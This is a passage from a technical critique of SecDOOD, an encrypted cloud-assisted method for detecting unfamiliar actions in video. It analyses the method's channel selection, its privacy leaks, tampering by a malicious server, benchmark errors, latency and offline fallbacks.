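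$$S(c)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{U\not\ni c}\frac{f(U\cup\{c\})-f(U)}{\binom{n-1}{|U|}}$$

The sum runs over every set $U$ of the other channels, including the empty set. $f(U)$ measures how useful the features are when only the channels in $U$ are present. The numerator is the improvement from adding channel $c$ to $U$. The denominator is the number of sets of the same size as $U$, so the formula averages the improvement within each size and then over all $n$ sizes.

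Suppose there are two channels. Usefulness is 0 with neither, 6 with channel A alone, 4 with channel B alone and 8 with both. Each improvement then has a weight of one half:

$$S(A)=\tfrac12(6-0)+\tfrac12(8-4)=5,\qquad S(B)=\tfrac12(4-0)+\tfrac12(8-6)=3$$

The two scores add up to 8, the usefulness of the full set, and SecDOOD would encrypt A and set B to zero.

The number of sets doubles with each added channel, so 20 channels have about a million. SecDOOD therefore estimates the scores from random samples. One common way is to put the channels in a random order, add them one at a time and record each improvement. In the example, A gets 6 and B gets 2 in the order A, B, while both get 4 in the order B, A. Averaging the two orders again gives 5 for A and 3 for B. With many channels, the average over a limited number of orders is approximate, and halving its error takes four times as many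 orders.

If these scores depend on the current video, the device has to compute them itself, because the server can't read the features. The amount of computation depends on $f$, which the paper doesn't define precisely. With 512 channels and 100 random orders, the device would evaluate $f$ 51,200 times. If $f$ used only the head's logits, each added channel would change ten logits with ten multiplications, for a manageable total of about half a million. If $f$ required running part of the backbone each time, the scoring would take far more computation than the training that SecDOOD is meant to avoid. If $f$ were one logit of a linear head, the device wouldn't need to sample, since each channel's Shapley value would be its feature times its weight.

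Li, Cai and colleagues report that SecDOOD needs 16% more arithmetic on the device than plain inference, mainly because of encryption and decryption. They don't give a separate figure for the importance scores or state the number of samples.

It's also uncertain how much the selection saves. When many numbers share a ciphertext, encryption time rises in steps. If each ciphertext holds 4,096 numbers, a device needs two for 5,000 features but only one for 2,500 or 1,250. This would explain why the paper found that encrypting all channels took much longer than encrypting half, while encrypting a quarter took about as long as half. A device whose features all fit in one ciphertext would save nothing by leaving some out.

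### The pattern of zeros can leak too

If the device sends the zeros unencrypted, the server can see which channels the device left out, and this pattern depends on the input. Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026), in *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*, tested how much such a pattern reveals. Their device sent only the largest 5% of its activations. They trained one network to reconstruct the image from the positions and values of these activations, and another to reconstruct it from the positions alone.

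The attacker's reconstructions from positions alone were almost as close to the original images as those from positions and values together, scoring 0.428 and 0.435 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. With photographs of faces, the attacker picked the right person out of 211 in 20.8% of attempts, about 44 times as often as by guessing, even though the reconstruction network wasn't trained on images of any of those people.

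SecDOOD's pattern should reveal less because it covers whole channels and doesn't show where in the picture something appears. With 512 channels, the choice of which half to keep can reveal at most 507 bits, while the positions in the first experiment could reveal roughly 2,300. Nobody has tested whether 507 bits are enough to recognize a person. The device can hide the pattern by putting the zeros inside the ciphertext, which adds no overhead if there is room. Alternatively, the manufacturer could use its own training data to choose one fixed set of channels in advance, which would stop the leak and remove the need to compute importance scores on the device.

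### Can the hypernetwork run on encrypted features?

The one-layer hypernetwork, $\Theta = A u + c$, is a set of weighted sums like the one in the example. The server has $A$ and $c$, and only the features $u$ are encrypted, so the computation uses up one level.

The size of the hypernetwork's output is a bigger obstacle. The final layer in Nguyen and colleagues' system produces one number per class, while a hypernetwork must produce all the weights and biases of that kind of layer. For 512 features and ten classes, that is 5,130 outputs instead of ten. Computing them takes the server 2.6 million multiplications, or at least 1,283 encrypted operations if each handles 2,048 numbers, plus rotations. If every input gets its own head, returning the ten logits instead would save nearly all of this work and bandwidth.

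Batch normalization poses no problem if the server uses fixed averages and standard deviations from training. Subtracting an average of 10 and dividing by a standard deviation of 2 is the same as multiplying by 0.5 and subtracting 5, and the server can build this into $A$ and $c$ in advance. If the server calculated the average and standard deviation of the current batch, it would have to divide by an encrypted number. It also couldn't combine uploads from different users in one batch, because ordinary homomorphic encryption can't mix data encrypted under different keys.

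For Kinetics-600, SecDOOD uses the two-layer version, which consumes at least two levels. A ReLU between the layers would require an encrypted comparison for each of the 2,048 or 3,584 hidden units. The paper mentions batch normalization there but no ReLU, so the network may be linear throughout. Even if it is, with 3,584 hidden units, 129 classes and only 512 features, the output layer would have 237 million weights, and generating one head would take at least 115,000 encrypted operations.

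Li, Cai and colleagues measured encryption and decryption on a MacBook Pro with an M1 Pro chip, which is far more powerful than a microcontroller. They don't report how long the server takes to generate a head from encrypted features, which encryption scheme or library they used, or whether the detection results came from encrypted features. The detection experiments may well have used unencrypted features with half the channels set to zero. If so, the results show the effect of leaving out channels but not of encryption.

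Encryption probably wouldn't reduce detection quality much, at least with one layer. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, it changed the logits by at most 0.03%. Speed is less certain, and timing the published hypernetwork on encrypted input would resolve that.

Encryption also protects only the features that the device uploads during use. The paper describes training the cloud model on "personal ID samples". If these are a user's own recordings, the server has already seen them unencrypted. The experiments use public datasets instead, and a manufacturer could similarly train on data from volunteers.

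### A server that returns a bad head

Islam and colleagues assume a server that may try to read the user's data but follows the protocol. They note that homomorphic encryption protects confidentiality but does not replace a secure channel. A hacked or dishonest server can return arbitrary weights.

The server could easily make the detector useless without anyone noticing. Suppose it adds 5 to every bias in the head. All the logits rise by 5, so the predicted classes and their softmax probabilities stay the same, but the energy score also rises by 5. The score of the truck from the earlier example would rise from 1.97 to 6.97 and pass the threshold of 3. The server can do this without reading the features, because encryption allows it to add a constant. This change doesn't affect MSP, but the server could defeat MSP by multiplying all the weights and biases by ten, which would raise the truck's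 highest probability from 62% to 99%.

Someone who intercepts the reply could do the same. In the weighted-sum example, adding 100 to the first number of the pair changes the decrypted answer from 22 to 23. A digital signature prevents this by letting the device check that the message came from the server unaltered. It doesn't help if the attacker controls the server and its signing key. For periodic updates, a manufacturer can test and sign each new head on an offline computer. A server that generates heads on request has to sign them immediately, and it can't read them if they're encrypted.

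After decrypting the head, the device can test it. Because the backbone doesn't change, the device can store its test examples as features instead of images. One hundred familiar and 100 OOD examples with 512 features each take about 100 KB at 8 bits per feature, and scoring them takes about a million multiplications. The device should reject a head that accepts many more of the OOD examples than the original head did, which would catch both tricks described above.

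A small test can miss a narrow attack. If a head wrongly accepts 3% of the OOD inputs that the original would flag, a test on 100 such inputs will catch at least one error about 95% of the time. If the head wrongly accepts only one kind of object, such as a certain obstacle, the test will probably miss it. An attacker who obtains the test examples could also design a head that passes. Each device should therefore keep some test examples that are unique to it and never leave the device.

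The device can also limit the damage from attacks that the test misses by keeping the original head as a fixed fallback and flagging every input that either head rejects. A malicious head can then add false alarms but can't suppress the original head's warnings. To let a legitimate new head remove false alarms, the device could allow it to override the original after a person has checked a sample of the inputs on which the two heads disagree. A Mahalanobis check is another safeguard, since no head can change its result.

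None of these defenses helps when an attacker manipulates the input. Small, deliberate changes to an image's pixels can make a detector mistake an unfamiliar object for a familiar one, or the reverse. A recent method designed to resist such attacks raised detection performance under attack from 37.8% to 80.1% with CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the unknown, and from 29.0% to 67.0% with the datasets swapped. The improved detectors still make many mistakes under attack, and SecDOOD's experiments don't include attacks of this kind. The risk matters most for products that someone has a reason to fool, such as security cameras.

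## How well does the cloud-generated detector work, and what does the connection cost?

SecDOOD detects unknown actions in video about as well as ordinary trained classifiers with standard OOD scores. It tends to outperform them when the unknown actions resemble the known ones, and to do worse when the unknown actions come from a different source. Its server sends the device a new classifier head of 0.8 to 43 MB. A car at 30 m/s would travel between half a meter and 261 meters before the head arrives, depending on the number of classes and the network speed.

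### Five video datasets and two kinds of baseline

The tests follow the *MultiOOD* benchmark, which uses five collections of short video clips. UCF101 and Kinetics-600 come from YouTube, and HMDB51 comes from films and YouTube. HAC shows people, animals and cartoon figures performing seven actions, such as sleeping and swimming. EPIC-Kitchens shows kitchen work filmed from the cook's viewpoint. The networks receive each clip's images and its optical flow.

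For near-OOD tests, the benchmark splits the actions in one dataset into known and unknown. HMDB51 has 25 known and 26 unknown actions, UCF101 has 50 and 51, EPIC-Kitchens has 4 and 4, and Kinetics-600 has 129 and 100. For far-OOD tests, the network learns 43 actions from HMDB51 or 229 from Kinetics-600, and the unknown clips come from the other four datasets, excluding overlapping actions.

Li, Cai and colleagues compare SecDOOD with classifiers that use standard scores such as MSP, nearest neighbor, ViM and GEN. They label these results "with on-device training", but the numbers come from MultiOOD, whose networks were trained on a desktop graphics card. The baselines need neither on-device training nor a connection, because a manufacturer could train the same networks in the cloud and install them once, and the device could then compute the scores with forward passes alone.

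The other two baselines are a randomly initialized classifier and a head generated by a randomly initialized hypernetwork. Their AUROCs, averaged over the unknown datasets in the far-OOD tests, range from 46% to 63%. Neither baseline is trained, so beating them shows only that SecDOOD's training works. The paper doesn't compare SecDOOD with a single head trained in the cloud, which would be the more useful comparison suggested earlier.

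### What the error rate counts

Both papers define FPR95 as the share of unknown (OOD) clips accepted when the detector accepts 95% of known clips. The published numbers don't fit this definition. With HMDB51 as the known data, the baselines' FPR95 values are all multiples of 1/877 (ViM's 5.93% on EPIC-Kitchens is 52/877, for example), whichever dataset supplies the unknown clips. The classification accuracies, which involve only known clips, are also multiples of 1/877.

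The 877 clips must therefore be the known ones. FPR95 in these tests is almost certainly the share of known clips flagged as unknown when the detector catches 95% of the unknown clips, as in Zhang and colleagues' image benchmark. A lower FPR95 is still better, and AUROC is unaffected.

### SecDOOD against standard scores

The table compares SecDOOD with the best standard score in each test. The far-OOD rows are averages over four unknown datasets, and the baseline figures come from MultiOOD.

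| Test | FPR95, SecDOOD | FPR95, best baseline | AUROC, SecDOOD | AUROC, best baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near, HMDB51 | 37.0% | 36.8% (ViM) | 88.7% | 88.5% (nearest neighbor) |
| Near, UCF101 | 7.5% | 12.1% (Mahalanobis) | 98.4% | 97.7% (ViM) |
| Near, EPIC-Kitchens | 62.7% | 75.9% (nearest neighbor) | 74.9% | 68.5% (GEN) |
| Near, Kinetics-600 | 62.4% | 64.1% (MSP) | 76.9% | 76.2% (MSP) |
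| Far, HMDB51 known | 22.2% | 16.7% (ViM) | 93.9% | 95.9% (ViM) |
| Far, Kinetics-600 known | 57.1% | 54.9% (GEN) | 82.2% | 80.3% (GEN) |

SecDOOD has the highest AUROC in five of the six tests and the lowest FPR95 in three. Its advantage is clearest on UCF101 and EPIC-Kitchens. On UCF101, it flags 77 of 1,030 known clips, compared with 125 for the best baseline. On near-OOD HMDB51, it flags 170 of 459 clips, compared with 169 for ViM.

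Choosing the best baseline separately for each test favors the baselines, because a manufacturer can't know in advance which score will do best. SecDOOD looks better against any single score, with a lower FPR95 than nearest neighbor in all six tests and a lower one than GEN in five. But the paper doesn't specify which score SecDOOD uses, so the choice of score may have helped SecDOOD too.

Even the better results would be hard to use in a product. With Kinetics-600 as the known data, a threshold strict enough to catch 95% of unknown clips would flag more than half of the familiar ones. With HMDB51 as the known data, SecDOOD's FPR95 is 5.0% on EPIC-Kitchens, the easiest far-OOD test, and 46.2% on UCF101. A detector may recognize the kitchen clips by their first-person camera angle without learning much about the actions.

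The table uses MultiOOD's baseline figures because SecDOOD's version contains copying errors. With HMDB51 as the known data, SecDOOD lists ViM's average AUROC as 93.93%, but the four results average 95.93%. This makes SecDOOD's own 93.85% look almost level with ViM when it is two points behind. In the near-OOD results for EPIC-Kitchens, SecDOOD lists several baselines with numbers that belong to the next row. These errors don't change which method wins any of the six tests.

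According to the paper's text, SecDOOD beats the best trained method on EPIC-Kitchens by 5.12 points of AUROC and 10.36 points of FPR95. But the tables show leads of 0.96 and 3.01 points with Kinetics-600 as the known data, and no other test gives the quoted pair. The claimed 38.4% reduction in FPR95 on UCF101 is correct as a relative change, since FPR95 falls from 12.14% to 7.48%, or by 4.66 points.

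### Better training narrows or reverses the lead

Li, Cai and colleagues say SecDOOD performs comparably to fully fine-tuned models. That is fair for models trained in the ordinary way, but the comparison leaves out MultiOOD's results for a better training method called A2D. A2D gives images and optical flow separate heads. It trains the heads' predictions to match for the correct action but differ for the others, which makes them more likely to conflict on an unknown action. An optional step, NP-Mix, creates artificial OOD examples by blending features from neighboring classes.

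With A2D, at least one standard score beats SecDOOD on AUROC in every test and on FPR95 in five of six. The exception is near-OOD EPIC-Kitchens, where SecDOOD's FPR95 of 62.7% is slightly better than the best A2D result, 63.3%. With A2D, ViM's FPR95 falls to 4.6% on near-OOD UCF101 and to 11.8% on far-OOD clips with HMDB51 as the known data, and GEN's is 50.2% with Kinetics-600 as the known data. A server might also be able to train SecDOOD's hypernetwork with A2D, but the paper doesn't test this.

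A newer score also improves detection without a server. Doorenbos, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Multi-Modal Action Recognition*, start from a network with three heads: one for images, one for optical flow and one for both combined. On familiar clips, the combined head's logits closely follow a weighted sum of the other two heads' logits. For class $c$, the estimate is

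$$\hat z_c = a_c\,z_c^{\text{image}} + b_c\,z_c^{\text{flow}} + d_c$$

An engineer fits the three constants on familiar clips before deployment. The device applies softmax to the estimated logits and to the combined head's real logits, then measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities. If the estimate for two classes is (6, 1) and the real logits are (6.1, 1), the probabilities are almost identical. If the estimate is (3, 1) but the real logits are (1, 2), the first class's probability is 88% from the estimate and 27% from the real logits, which suggests an unfamiliar clip.

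The final score combines this distance with the logits and a Mahalanobis distance along the directions in which familiar features vary least. Computing it requires only forward passes. On a graphics card, a full test took 930 seconds, compared with 920 for GEN. Using 1% of the examples reserved for fitting changed the results little.

On far-OOD clips, the method's FPR95 averages 10.1% with HMDB51 as the known data and 39.7% with Kinetics-600, far below SecDOOD's 22.2% and 57.1%. On near-OOD clips, it averages 43.1% over the four datasets, compared with 42.4% for SecDOOD. Part of the far-OOD advantage comes from the underlying networks, which Doorenbos and colleagues trained with DPU, a successor to A2D by SecDOOD's lead author and others.

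### How much could a second run change?

SecDOOD's results don't include a measure of how much they vary between training runs. Doorenbos and colleagues didn't test SecDOOD, but they retrained A2D and DPU three times each on the same benchmark. The table compares DPU's published FPR95 with the mean and standard deviation of the new runs, using scores based on logits or probabilities.

| Test | Published | Three new runs |
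| --- | --- | --- |
| Near, UCF101 | 7.6% | 10.0% ± 4.6 |
| Near, EPIC-Kitchens | 63.8% | 70.7% ± 2.1 |
| Far, HMDB51 known, Kinetics-600 unknown | 7.2% | 19.3% ± 0.2 |
| Far, HMDB51 known, UCF101 unknown | 36.4% | 27.2% ± 1.9 |
| Far, HMDB51 known, average of four | 17.1% | 16.9% |

Results for single datasets changed by as much as 12 points, although the average over four barely did. Some of the difference may come from the choice of score. SecDOOD's 4.7-point lead on UCF101 is about as large as the standard deviation of DPU's runs there, so a repeat could easily shrink it. A2D's result on near-OOD EPIC-Kitchens also worsened from 65.3% to 70.0% when retrained, so SecDOOD's 62.7% may be a lucky run too. ViM's lead in the HMDB51 far-OOD test is an average over four datasets, so it is more trustworthy.

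### Discarding half the channels

SecDOOD normally uploads only the half of the feature channels that it ranks as most important and sets the rest to zero. Li, Cai and colleagues report results for different ways of choosing channels in ten tests: the four near-OOD tests and six far-OOD pairs of datasets. Averaging over these tests gives:

| Channels kept | Average FPR95 |
| --- | --- |
| All | 48.7% |
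| Random half | 48.3% |
| Selected half | 45.1% |
| Selected quarter | 53.9% |

A random half of the channels does about as well as all of them, so the features contain a lot of redundancy. Choosing the half by importance instead of at random lowers FPR95 in all ten tests, but by less than 2.5 points in seven of them. Most of the average gain comes from near-OOD UCF101 and the two tests with HAC as the unknown data. The random half has a slightly better AUROC in two tests.

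Surprisingly, the selected half also beats using every channel, even though a well-trained hypernetwork could learn to ignore the useless ones. Li, Cai and colleagues suggest that the selection removes noise. The hypernetwork may also be overfitting when it receives all the channels, which would be a problem with the training rather than a benefit of the selection. The researchers also chose to keep half the channels partly because of these results, so the 45.1% is probably a little optimistic.

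One set of numbers also looks like a copying error. With Kinetics-600 as the known data and UCF101 as the unknown, a random half and a selected quarter give the same two results, 70.89% and 72.84%.

Results for a random half of the channels depend on which half is drawn, so a fair comparison would average several draws and retrain the network for each. It should also include one fixed set of channels chosen before deployment, which would avoid the leak described earlier.

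### How much arithmetic does the device save?

Li, Cai and colleagues calculate that the SecDOOD device does about a third of the arithmetic needed to train the classifier and backbone locally, and 16% more than plain inference. But once local training ends, the trained device runs plain inference, while a SecDOOD device that requests a head for every input keeps doing 16% more arithmetic.

In the earlier training example, 8,000 steps took as much arithmetic as 24,000 inferences. At 0.16 of an inference per input, SecDOOD's overhead reaches that total after

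$$\frac{24{,}000}{0.16} = 150{,}000$$

inputs, or about 42 hours at one input per second. A device that requests a head once per session would avoid nearly all of this overhead. So would a device with a fixed head trained in the cloud, and it wouldn't need to encrypt anything.

The count is also a poor guide to speed, because it covers floating-point operations, while homomorphic encryption mostly uses integer arithmetic. It also leaves out the energy used by the radio. A designer might save more by dropping the optical flow, which takes extra work to compute. In one of Doorenbos and colleagues' tests, with EPIC-Kitchens as the known data and Kinetics as the unknown, their detector had an FPR95 of 15.4% with images alone and 12.8% with both images and optical flow.

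### The wait for a new head

Each upload is 0.18 MB, but the download grows by about 0.19 MB per class, because the head needs a set of weights for each class. Li, Cai and colleagues calculate transmission times for four download speeds, assuming that uploads run at a quarter of the download speed. The table gives the total upload and download time for their slowest 4G and fastest 5G cases, and the distance a vehicle travels in that time at 30 m/s (108 km/h).

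| Known actions | Download | Wait at 5 MB/s | Distance | Wait at 100 MB/s | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 (EPIC-Kitchens) | 0.79 MB | 0.30 s | 9 m | 0.02 s | 0.5 m |
| 25 (HMDB51) | 4.75 MB | 1.09 s | 33 m | 0.06 s | 1.7 m |
| 43 (HMDB51) | 8.08 MB | 1.76 s | 53 m | 0.09 s | 2.6 m |
| 50 (UCF101) | 9.40 MB | 2.02 s | 61 m | 0.10 s | 3.0 m |
| 129 (Kinetics-600) | 24.17 MB | 4.98 s | 149 m | 0.25 s | 7.5 m |
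| 229 (Kinetics-600) | 42.81 MB | 8.71 s | 261 m | 0.44 s | 13 m |

For the largest head, the download alone takes 8.56 seconds at 5 MB/s and 0.43 seconds at 100 MB/s.

The real wait would be longer than the published times, which are the file size divided by the connection speed and so leave out encryption, decryption, the server's work and network latency. They also assume that the device gets the full speed. If a busy cell provides only 1 MB/s, the largest head takes 43 seconds to download, and the vehicle travels almost 1.3 kilometers in that time.

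The wait matters more the more often the device requests a head, but the paper doesn't specify how often that is. If every clip needs its own head, the device can't judge a clip until the head arrives, so the vehicle covers these distances in addition to what it travels while the detector runs. That would rule out using the larger heads for emergency braking on a slow network. Requesting the largest head once per second would also use 154 GB of data an hour.

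If the device requests a head only occasionally, it can keep checking clips with its current head while the new one downloads. The detector therefore keeps working during the 261 meters the vehicle travels in the slowest download. Requesting the largest head once an hour uses about 1 GB of data a day. At that rate, an 8.7-second wait hardly matters, and it is more important that the head stays suitable for the whole hour.

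The downloads could probably be smaller. At four bytes per weight, 0.19 MB per class would hold about 47,000 weights. A one-layer hypernetwork that produced heads of that size for the 50 UCF101 actions would need roughly 440 GB, more than the memory of the six graphics cards in the experiments' server. The actual heads are therefore probably much smaller, and encryption may account for most of the download size.

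### Missing tests

Li, Cai and colleagues give autonomous driving and medical diagnosis as reasons for building SecDOOD, but they didn't test it on driving or medical data. OpenMIBOOD showed that detection results on natural images don't carry over to medical ones, so results on action videos may not either. They also didn't run SecDOOD on a phone, robot board or vehicle computer, so their measurements don't show whether it would be fast enough on a real device.

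The paper gives no classification accuracy for SecDOOD either. A generated head could detect unknown actions well and still misclassify known ones. MultiOOD reports accuracy beside every detection result, so the comparison would have been easy to include. With HMDB51 as the known data in the far-OOD tests, for example, most of the trained baselines classify 87.2% of known clips correctly.

### When the connection fails

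Li, Cai and colleagues don't describe what a SecDOOD device should do without a connection. A vehicle in a tunnel or a portable ultrasound scanner in a basement would need a fallback that the manufacturer has designed and tested.

The simplest fallback is a general head, trained in the cloud on the same backbone and stored on the device before sale. The device should also keep its most recent tailored head, along with its threshold, its arrival time and the conditions it was made for. If the connection drops, the device can keep using the tailored head while those conditions hold. It should switch to the general head when the tailored one reaches an age limit, or sooner if the surroundings clearly change, such as from day to night.

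If the server hasn't replied by a set deadline, the device should test the input with a stored head rather than treat it as familiar by default. It should also keep the current head until the new one has fully arrived and passed a check on stored examples. During the replacement, the device has to store the general, current and new heads, which together take about 2.4 MB with 4 classes and 128 MB with 229.

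The device can save features from suspicious inputs and upload them later. At 0.18 MB each, about 550 fit in 100 MB. The device should discard features that no longer match its surroundings, because a head made from them could be wrong by the time it arrives. A fleet operator has to keep the vehicles from all requesting a head the moment a network outage ends. If 1,000 vehicles request the largest head at once, the server has to send 43 GB. Adding a random delay of a few minutes to each request would spread the load.

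Nobody has measured how much worse SecDOOD's detection would be offline. The results for conventional classifiers suggest the loss could be small, and on far-OOD inputs a good fixed detector might do better than the generated head. But those classifiers use fine-tuned backbones, which a SecDOOD device doesn't have. A manufacturer would have to disconnect the actual device, run the same test clips with the general head and with tailored heads of different ages, and use the results to set the age limit.
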